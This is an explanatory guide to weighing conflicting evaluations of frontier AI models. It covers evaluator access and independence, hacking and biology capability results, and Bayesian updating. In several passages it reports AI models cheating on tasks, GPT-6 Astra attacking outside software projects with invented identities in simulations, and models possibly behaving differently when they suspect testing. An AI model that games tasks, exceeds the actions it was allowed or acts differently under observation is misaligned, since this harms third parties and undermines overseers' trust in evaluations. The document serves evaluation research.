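|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

They believe the levels match three standards in the EU code, which calls for "appropriate" access without describing it. The levels also help check claims of generous access. For example, METR had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards off and could see its raw reasoning, but the taxonomy classes this as black-box access (AL1) because METR could not fine-tune the model or look inside it. So even one of the better-equipped outside evaluations was done with AL1 access, although OpenAI also told METR about incidents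 inside the company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which rate how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions. They are designed for audits of a whole company's safety and security, of which capability tests are only one part. At AAL-1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At AAL-2 they see more private information, take less on trust and look at the company more broadly. At AAL-3 they assume still less, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. The Decoder described AAL-4 as strong enough to support international agreements.

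Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for leading AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. So for now, an outside evaluator can't rule out that a developer supplied a weaker version of the model or left out an awkward result. There is little reason to suspect this in any particular case, but even a very careful outside evaluation depends partly on the developer's honesty.

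### AEF-1 and SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, a voluntary standard and checklist of minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The evaluator must have enough technical access for what it is assessing. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest.

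SecureBio has published how it applies AEF-1, which it helped write. It asks developers for a version of the model close to the one they will release and another without safeguards, and tells readers which versions it got. It must disclose any inadequate access in its public report. SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

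Some of SecureBio's rules go further than AEF-1. It keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody and compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest. It also gives developers only summary statistics for its private tests, so that they can't tell which tasks a model failed and train it on them.

The checklist was useful with GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio disclosed that it had narrowed its assessment to fit the five business days of pre-release testing that OpenAI had agreed to. NPR reported that SecureBio then received only four. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

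Four days is enough to ask a model hundreds of biology questions, and SecureBio's scores on such questions tend to be reliable, as its agreement with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol's virology score suggests. Four days is much less likely to be enough for agentic tasks, where evaluators may need to adapt the harness and rerun failures. A high score from those four days would still be good evidence of the model's ability, but a low score on an agentic task would be weak evidence that the model lacked it. The parts of the assessment that SecureBio dropped provide no evidence.

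SecureBio had more time with GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn. It received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November (15 weekdays). OpenAI initially supplied a version with its external biology filters off but its trained refusals supposedly intact. On the DNA-screening test, that version refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported preliminary findings within the first week. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which SecureBio found refused every request. A four-day test might have caught the problem, but it would have left no time to check the fix.

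Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed rushed testing on the developers' bargaining power and called for laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

From January 2028, Illinois law will require developers of leading models with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The audits cover compliance, so they won't necessarily give evaluators more time to test what a model can do.

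### Who controls publication

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that these reviewers would check for confidential information and leave its conclusions about risk alone. METR reports that it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

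The right to block mattered here because METR's main reassurance, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, was based partly on scores OpenAI had shared in confidence, so OpenAI could probably have blocked it.

The reassurance is still as sound as its evidence if METR would have written the same thing without needing OpenAI's approval. A developer's veto does more harm when it keeps a report from being published. Suppose four evaluators test Heron, three find that it can break into an office network, and the developer blocks those three reports. The public would see one reassuring report and no sign of a disagreement. An evaluator might also soften a conclusion to get it approved. Developers could show where reports are missing by listing every outside evaluation they arrange, whether or not a report is published.

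The developer's control over the evaluation also matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that both parties agree on access rights before work begins, which makes it harder for a developer to restrict access once an evaluator finds something worrying. It also warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment.

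Developers have even more control over their own results. No outsider approves a system card, and a reader can't tell which tests a developer ran but didn't report. Anyone who trusts METR's report less because of OpenAI's veto should trust OpenAI's own report even less, for the same reason.

### Money, jobs and other business

METR has reasons to stay on good terms with developers. It wants to keep testing their unreleased models, and it has disclosed that it doesn't pay for all the computing it uses on their products. Otherwise it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, according to NPR. These ties could make METR too lenient, but it did publish its findings about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, which OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed.

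SecureBio sometimes asks developers to pay for an assessment, and says so in its reports. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. An evaluator could still worry about losing the next contract. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, which would make it harder for any one developer to punish an evaluator by withholding money. The industry's association would start the fund, though, so developers might keep some collective influence.

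The consulting firm Accenture has a more direct conflict. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture staff would work as embedded evaluators, with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so a damaging evaluation could hurt sales of those tools. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict.

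That month, more than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum. One condition is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture appears not to meet it. Accenture may well learn things about Anthropic's models that METR or SecureBio could not, but it also has more reason than they do to withhold unfavorable findings.

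A conflict of interest can also bias an evaluator against a developer. In November OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, but would not bar the arrangement. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If the stake influenced Goodfire's work, it would presumably make the findings about OpenAI harsher.

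Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1's question about employment because it covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, leaving out job offers, recent employment and past consulting. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. During METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to AEF-1's question.

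The criticism of the checklist question is fair, and adding a period of several years would be an easy fix. But Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured". AEF-1 has a general rule that evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts, which ought to cover a pending job. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the checklist question required. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, though, and METR could have kept that person off the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues would go further and require a cooling-off period for anyone moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction.

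### Government evaluators and national interests

Government institutes don't depend on developers for money, but they answer to governments that want their own countries' companies to succeed. CAISI, for example, has an interest in American leadership. Hurel and colleagues note that CAISI's mandate changed in 2025 to focus on national security, including weaknesses in the AI systems of America's adversaries. This focus gives CAISI more reason to look for faults in Chinese models than in American ones.

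The terms of the US government's early access to models are also hard for outsiders to judge. The framework for this access was confidential in September 2026, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* urged the president to publish it.

National interests can also determine who gets to test a model. Anthropic gave American evaluators, but not the UK's AISI, access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it on 1 September 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access. AISI did test another American model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

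Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new leading model. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its article, and AISI did not say in its statement whether it had tested either model. The reports are plausible because they quote an official defending the policy, but it is unclear whether AISI received the models later.

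If AISI has not published a result for one of these models, it may simply have had no access. AISI's loss of access matters more because CAISI seems to have stopped reporting publicly on leading American models. If the only government agencies testing a model before release are American and they publish nothing, the public has to rely on the developer and the private evaluators the developer chose.

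### Whether to trust the developer or the outsider more

The best argument for trusting developers is that they can run tests that outsiders can't. They can fine-tune the model, examine its internals, compare it with every earlier checkpoint and start testing months before release. They also know what data they trained it on. An outside evaluator can be independent and still miss an ability because its tests were too short or shallow.

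But these advantages help the reader only if the developer uses them and reports what it finds. A developer that wants to release a model on schedule has a reason to stop testing once the results are acceptable. Outsiders usually have less at stake in the release, and may know more about a particular danger than the developer's staff. SecureBio, for instance, has virologists question the models directly. Outsiders can also find problems that the developer has missed or not yet fixed, as the GPT-6.2 Astra case suggests.

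Which side deserves more trust depends on the claim. Access matters most when a test finds nothing, because a tester with deeper access is more likely to have found the ability if it existed. A developer's failure to find a dangerous ability can therefore be stronger evidence that the ability is absent than an outsider's failure, if the developer describes its methods in enough detail for others to judge them. Without that detail, readers have only the developer's word, and the developer benefits from finding nothing.

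Independence matters most for judgements that readers can't check, such as which attempts to count as cheating or whether a worrying result is worth mentioning. On those questions, an outside evaluator with full control over its report should usually carry more weight than the developer. When a test finds an ability, the main question is whether the success was genuine, and records of the attempts are better evidence of that than the evaluator's reputation.

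### What to ask of a report

These questions apply to developers' reports as well as outsiders':

| Question | How the answer should change the report's weight |
|---|---|
| Did the testers have a version without safeguards? | If not, a low score shows little about what the model can do, though it may show what the public can get from it. |
| Could they read the raw reasoning? | If not, be more cautious about unexplained failures and about surprising successes. |
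| Could they fine-tune the model? | If not, give low scores less weight, especially if users can fine-tune it themselves. |
| How many business days did they have? | With fewer than 20, give less weight to failures on agentic tasks. Scores on knowledge questions suffer less. |
| Did they rely on the developer's private results? | If so, treat the conclusions that depend on them as partly the developer's own. |
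| Could the developer block or edit the report? | If so, don't take the absence of bad news as good news. |
| Who pays the testers, and what other business or job prospects do they have with the developer? | Give less weight to judgements that suit those interests, and more to findings that go against them. |
| Does a competitor or a government have a stake in the result? | Make the same adjustment for that party's interests. |

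Many reports leave some of these questions unanswered. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which applied AEF-1 to a set of evaluation projects, had to judge access and independence from outward signs because the contracts were secret. If a report doesn't mention the evaluator's access, the reader should ask about it and meanwhile assume it was black-box and brief, since evaluators who had better access can easily say so.

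## Judging whether the results support the same claim about danger

Two evaluators can test the same model with equal effort and full access and still publish conclusions that sound contradictory, because they may have measured different things. A model may score higher than any expert on a biology exam but be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. Before deciding which result to believe, a reader should check whether both results are about the same claim.

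### Capability, safeguards and uplift

NTI's working group distinguishes three kinds of evaluation. A capability test measures how well a model performs set tasks. A safeguard test checks whether refusals, filters and other controls stop the model from giving harmful help. An uplift study compares how well people do with and without the model.

Suppose a model called Heron breaks into 12 of 20 practice computers with its safeguards off, while its public version refuses 99% of hacking requests. Students who use the public version break into no more computers than students who don't. One evaluator could call Heron dangerous, another safe, and a third useless to amateurs, without any of them making a testing mistake.

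Heron's 12 files don't show that an attacker could get the same performance from Heron, or that real networks resemble the practice computers. The refusals are evidence only about one set of controls, not about what a thief could do with a copy that lacked them. The students' results depend on who they were, what they tried to do, which version they used and what other help they had. They also depend on whether the study had enough students to detect an effect that would matter.

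None of the three directly measures danger. The working group, which deals with biology, argues that a claim about increased risk needs a threat model, a description of the attacker, the setting and the route from the model to the harm. The claim also needs evidence that the model makes a difficult step on that route easier or makes the harm worse. If an attacker mainly lacks materials or laboratory skill, a model that scores higher on a knowledge test adds little risk. A model that can work out why an experiment failed is more worrying, because it may get the attacker past a step where they would otherwise have given up.

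The same reasoning applies to hacking, where an attacker may struggle to find a flaw, exploit it, or evade the network's defenders. Much of the argument over Claude Mythos Preview came from treating these three abilities as one.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview, and what AISI tested

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it reported large improvements in finding software flaws and in working out how to exploit them. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and instead gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which offered up to $100 million in usage credits for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

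AISI ran two kinds of test. The simpler kind was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

That was not far from what other models could do. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's later comparison on expert-level tasks, in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. These percentages are all consistent with 105 attempts per model, such as five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If that is how AISI ran the test, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by only three successes, which is not a meaningful difference.

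The other kind of test was The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in which a model has to combine such skills instead of using them one at a time. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. AISI reported in May that GPT-5.5 had since matched those three completions. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the attack six times, but ten attempts each are too few to rank the models.

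AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, because the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

AISI's conclusion is compatible with Anthropic's announcement but doesn't confirm its most striking part. Anthropic's evidence was about unknown flaws in widely used, heavily tested software, while AISI's was about moving through a vulnerable network that AISI had built. A model could be excellent at one of these tasks without being excellent at the other.

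### The sceptics' case

Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests, and that GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools.

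In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and judged the two skills separately. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests into one index to assess how well models exploit known flaws. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

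Those who had called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal were partly right. Some published scores came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had given its Glasswing partners a much stronger version. Several of the tests were also too easy to show a large gap between the models. Newer, harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, did show one.

This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was a big advance in exploiting flaws, although Anthropic created and ran one of the four tests that produced much of the jump in the index. The others included AISI's simulated attacks and the two newer tests, so the conclusion doesn't depend on Anthropic's word.

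The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview may have been much better at finding them. It could also be that companies with millions of dollars in credits were looking much harder, and that an older model with the same budget would have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI could not tell these explanations apart, but someone could by running an older model with the same budget on the same code as it was before the fixes.

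AISLE's result doesn't settle the question either, because AISLE gave its models the relevant piece of code, and recognising a flaw there is much easier than searching a whole program for it. The curl result is more informative because it came from a real search, but other AI tools had already checked curl, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thought Mythos Preview was better mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. That would still save security staff a lot of time.

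The sceptics' remaining argument is that GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe. OpenAI released the model with safeguards against hacking, and attackers may need months to make use of a new tool, so a few weeks without a catastrophe shows little about what the model could do for someone who got past those safeguards.

Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws held up well, and AISI's tests separately showed that Mythos Preview could attack weak networks on its own. In June, it was still unproven that the model was also much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Nobody had shown that it could defeat a well-defended organisation, but Anthropic's decision to restrict access did not depend on that, because a model that exploits flaws faster than companies can fix them is dangerous even if it cannot defeat strong defences.

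### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

Five months later, OpenAI made a stronger claim about GPT-6 Astra, and outside evaluators largely supported it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached "Critical", the company's highest threshold for hacking. A model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" (those whose owners have added protections and closed off easy ways in). It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

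OpenAI's main evidence came from giving Astra a browser and an operating system to attack, both widely used and hardened. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself working as assistants. OpenAI's experts supervised but were not allowed to suggest ideas.

After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, including an escape from the sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control within 12 hours.

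Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one recalled from its training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws.

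In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports testing Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a common database system, a browser and a mobile phone. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

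OpenAI and Irregular therefore seem to disagree about whether Astra can break into hardened systems, probably in part because they use "hardened" differently. Irregular's browser challenge had the sandbox switched off, so Irregular didn't count Astra's success as a complete attack on a browser. OpenAI's second browser attack, on the official release, would presumably have met a stricter standard.

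The rest of the difference in results may be due to how much time and computing Astra was given. OpenAI let Astra work on one browser for 41 hours with dozens of assistants, while Irregular gives no time or token limits in its report. OpenAI's successes are the better guide to what Astra can do, and seven failures in Irregular's hardest category are too few to rule out much.

OpenAI's evidence is also incomplete, because one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI had to generalise from two successes to conclude that Astra met the first condition. Irregular's results make that generalisation more plausible by showing that Astra can find unknown flaws in many kinds of product, though not in fully hardened ones. Outsiders can't yet check OpenAI's two attacks, because the company is withholding the products' names until their makers can fix the flaws. But the rating went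 against OpenAI's commercial interest, since it required stronger safeguards and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI could have argued against the rating by insisting on the literal meaning of "many".

### AISI's hardened network

AISI's evidence came three months later and is more relevant to the second condition. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI told the models to take control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network but gave them no advice on how to do it. AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

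GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, but its success rate would be lower if some of the unfinished runs had stopped for reasons that would also stop a real attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, succeeded in all 12 attempts, and Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run took about 43 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff, and AISI had disabled one important Windows defence for technical reasons. A mistake in setting up the router also made the network less hardened than AISI had intended, because it let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the computers meant to block the way.

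Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the design, warned that the result did not show that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

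OpenAI, Irregular and AISI all found that Astra was far better at hacking than Sol and could carry out difficult attacks without human guidance. Zero Energy supports OpenAI's claim about hardened targets, though the router leaves some doubt. None of the three tested Astra against a well-run company with people watching its network. OpenAI's threshold doesn't require that, so the rating was reasonable, but the missing test matters to a company deciding how worried to be about its own network.

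### What a model can do and what it tends to do

OpenAI and AISI also published findings on how Astra behaves, and these are easier to mistake for a contradiction. OpenAI reported that Astra was much more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions. In a test where the task was very hard or impossible and a nearby system offered a way to cheat, Sol tried to attack that system 56% of the time and Astra never did. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than Sol.

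AISI had placed Astra in a simulated hacking test in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, for example by inventing identities and offering malicious code. It attacked them in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out using it.

The findings are fairly consistent with each other, since OpenAI's claim was mainly about explicit restrictions and most of AISI's cases involved unclear ones. Both tests are also limited because a model may act differently if it suspects it is in a simulation, and Astra often considered that possibility in AISI's runs. Neither finding is evidence for or against the "Critical" rating, because a model that rarely tries to attack a company may still be able to.

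### Biology: expert scores on paper

Biology has the widest gap between what models score and what people have been shown to do with them. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on four written tests. On the virology test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, the model scored 52% and beat every expert who had taken it. It also outscored the experts on the other three tests, except for one person who had answered only two questions.

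The virology test is difficult because each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and no others. The 36 virologists who took it averaged 22%, according to OpenAI's system card for Astra. The card also shows that models don't beat experts on everything. Astra scored 41% on 108 open-ended questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, or 45% if refusals count as successes. Both scores are below the warning level of 54%, the score that put a scientist in the top fifth of a group of 19 scientists with doctorates.

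OpenAI uses these tests to decide whether a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. As a precaution, it treats Astra as having reached that level, but notes that laboratory uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". A written test can show that a model knows how to fix a failed experiment, but not that a beginner will describe the failure properly, understand the answer and have the skill to carry it out.

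### Biology: what novices achieved in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose their main measure in advance.

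That measure was whether a participant completed the core tasks. With AI, 4 of 77 participants did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but it fell just short of significance (p = 0.059).

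Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a moderate reduction as well as a large increase. They had not planned this analysis in advance, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

A second study found a large effect, but on computer-based tasks instead of laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices problems from eight sets of security-relevant biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

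Both studies can be right. Models answer questions very well, and novices can pass on much of what the models tell them when the task is to give an answer. In a laboratory, novices also have to keep cells alive, avoid contamination, measure tiny volumes and notice when something has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so some knowledge is lost even before the laboratory work begins.

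The models in the laboratory study were weaker than today's, but that can't fully explain the study's results. Before the study began, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already scored 44% on SecureBio's virology test, about twice the experts' average. Most of the novices in the study still failed.

### Whether the laboratory study could have found an effect

The study's main result can be hard to interpret because very few people in either group finished the core tasks. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups is roughly −9 to +6 percentage points. It is therefore unlikely that AI in mid-2025 enabled a large share of novices to do the whole job.

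The results don't rule out a smaller effect that might still matter. The completion rate without AI was 6.6%, so an increase of 6 points would nearly double it. If AI had doubled the rate, a study of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of getting a significant result. For that chance to be 80%, the rate with AI would have had to reach about 22%, more than three times the rate without it. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require around 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

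How much a doubling matters depends on the threat model. Doubling the share of people who succeed would be alarming if thousands with bad intentions were trying, but it would matter much less if almost nobody were trying or if obtaining materials were the harder problem. The participants were ordinary novices, who may differ from attackers in persistence and prior knowledge. The study provides no evidence about whether AI helps trained biologists.

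Taken together, the evidence suggests that AI gave novices some help in the laboratory in 2025, probably much less than the written tests implied. A developer would be wrong to cite this study as proof that its model was safe, as would a critic who cited SecureBio's scores as proof that beginners can now make a virus. AI may well help novices more now, since SecureBio measured Astra at 58% on the virology test, 14 points above o3, and people have had another year to learn how to use these tools. Only a new laboratory study could show how much has changed, but the models in such a study are usually out of date by the time it is finished.

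### AI research: what staff report and what a trial measured

Developers also assess whether their models speed up AI research, partly by asking their own staff. In *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), 132 engineers and researchers estimated on average that Claude made them 50% more productive. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 staff. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work in the same time.

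METR's randomised trial, published in July 2025, gives a reason to doubt such estimates. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

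The trial is now old, and METR's follow-up in February 2026 suggested the opposite. For ten of the original programmers, AI cut the time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new programmers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result was statistically significant, and both probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and AI probably helps most on those tasks. METR considered the data too unreliable to give a good estimate and began redesigning the experiment.

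A doubling of output would mean halving the time per task, a far larger gain than any METR measured. But the two sources don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic's staff had newer models than the programmers in the first trial and worked on different problems. They could also count work they would never have attempted without AI, whereas METR timed tasks that had already been chosen. However, Anthropic's staff may, like the programmers, overestimate how much AI helps them, and they are rating their own employer's product. Their figures are good evidence that they find the model useful, but poor evidence of how much it increases their output.

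OpenAI relies more on capability tests, which avoid that bias but don't show how much a model speeds up the company's research. One test uses 41 real bugs from that research, each of which took experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, but researchers may spend most of their time on other things, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

A developer could get better evidence by running its own trial. Few staff would now agree to work without AI, but the developer could randomly assign tasks to its newest model or the previous one, and have people who don't know which model was used judge the results. That would measure what the new model adds, which is more relevant to deciding whether to release it.

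## Combining conflicting results and deciding what to do

Sometimes two results still conflict after all the checks described so far. Someone then has to combine them into a single judgement, often within days because a release is pending.

### Four simple rules and where they fail

Readers who rely only on the outside evaluator can miss a capability, even though that evaluator usually has less to gain than the developer. Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target, but the model broke into a hardened browser in OpenAI's tests.

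Relying on the developer's result can also be a mistake. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test. According to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer instead of every true one. In SecureBio's harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI's version may have been too easy to show any further improvement. SecureBio published its recommended format after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI was not ignoring its advice.

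Averaging the two sides' results understates capability when one side's elicitation was poor. Barnett and Thiergart cite GPT-4 Turbo's scores of 5% with a weak harness and 71% with a better one. These average 38%, about half the score the model had already achieved. If three more testers used the weak harness and also got 5%, the average would drop to 18%, although nobody would have learned anything new about the model.

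Averaging is right when the results differ only by chance. If two parties each ran Heron 10 times under identical conditions, and it succeeded 3 times for one and 6 times for the other, the best estimate of its success rate is the pooled 9 in 20, or 45%, with a 95% interval of 23% to 68%.

Taking the highest score makes sense if scores are lower bounds on what a model can do, which they are only if the successes are genuine. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest score would be a time horizon of 270 hours, which METR got by counting cheating as success. Taking the highest score also favours results inflated by leaked answers or luck. If five evaluators measure the same model and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest will be about 3.5 points too high on average.

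A reader can improve this rule by discarding successes that came from cheating or leaks before taking the highest score. But the rule would still ignore failures, which are also evidence when the test is good.

### Updating on both results

Bayes' rule uses both successes and failures. It starts with a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the test results, and adjusts it according to how likely each result would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

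Suppose the claim is that Heron can break into an ordinary office network without human help. All the numbers here are invented. The prior is 30%, perhaps because Heron's predecessor came close. The developer's test has a sensitivity of 0.5, so it would detect the ability half the time if Heron had it, and a false positive rate of 0.05, so it would show a success 5% of the time if Heron didn't. The test finds nothing. An outside evaluator's test, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, then shows a success.

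Imagine 100,000 models that look exactly like Heron before testing. This is how many of them would be left after each result:

| Stage | Models with the ability | Models without it | Probability that Heron has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 30,000 | 70,000 | 30% |
| Developer's test finds nothing | 15,000 | 66,500 | 18% |
| Outside test succeeds | 12,000 | 6,650 | 64% |
| Outside test succeeds, with a false positive rate of 0.01 | 12,000 | 665 | 95% |

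The last row assumes that someone reads the transcripts, the full records of what Heron did, and that this check cuts the outside test's false positive rate to 0.01. If the transcripts instead showed that Heron had cheated, the success would be little evidence of capability, and the estimate would fall back to roughly 18%.

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after = odds before × P(result if Heron has the ability) / P(result if it lacks it)

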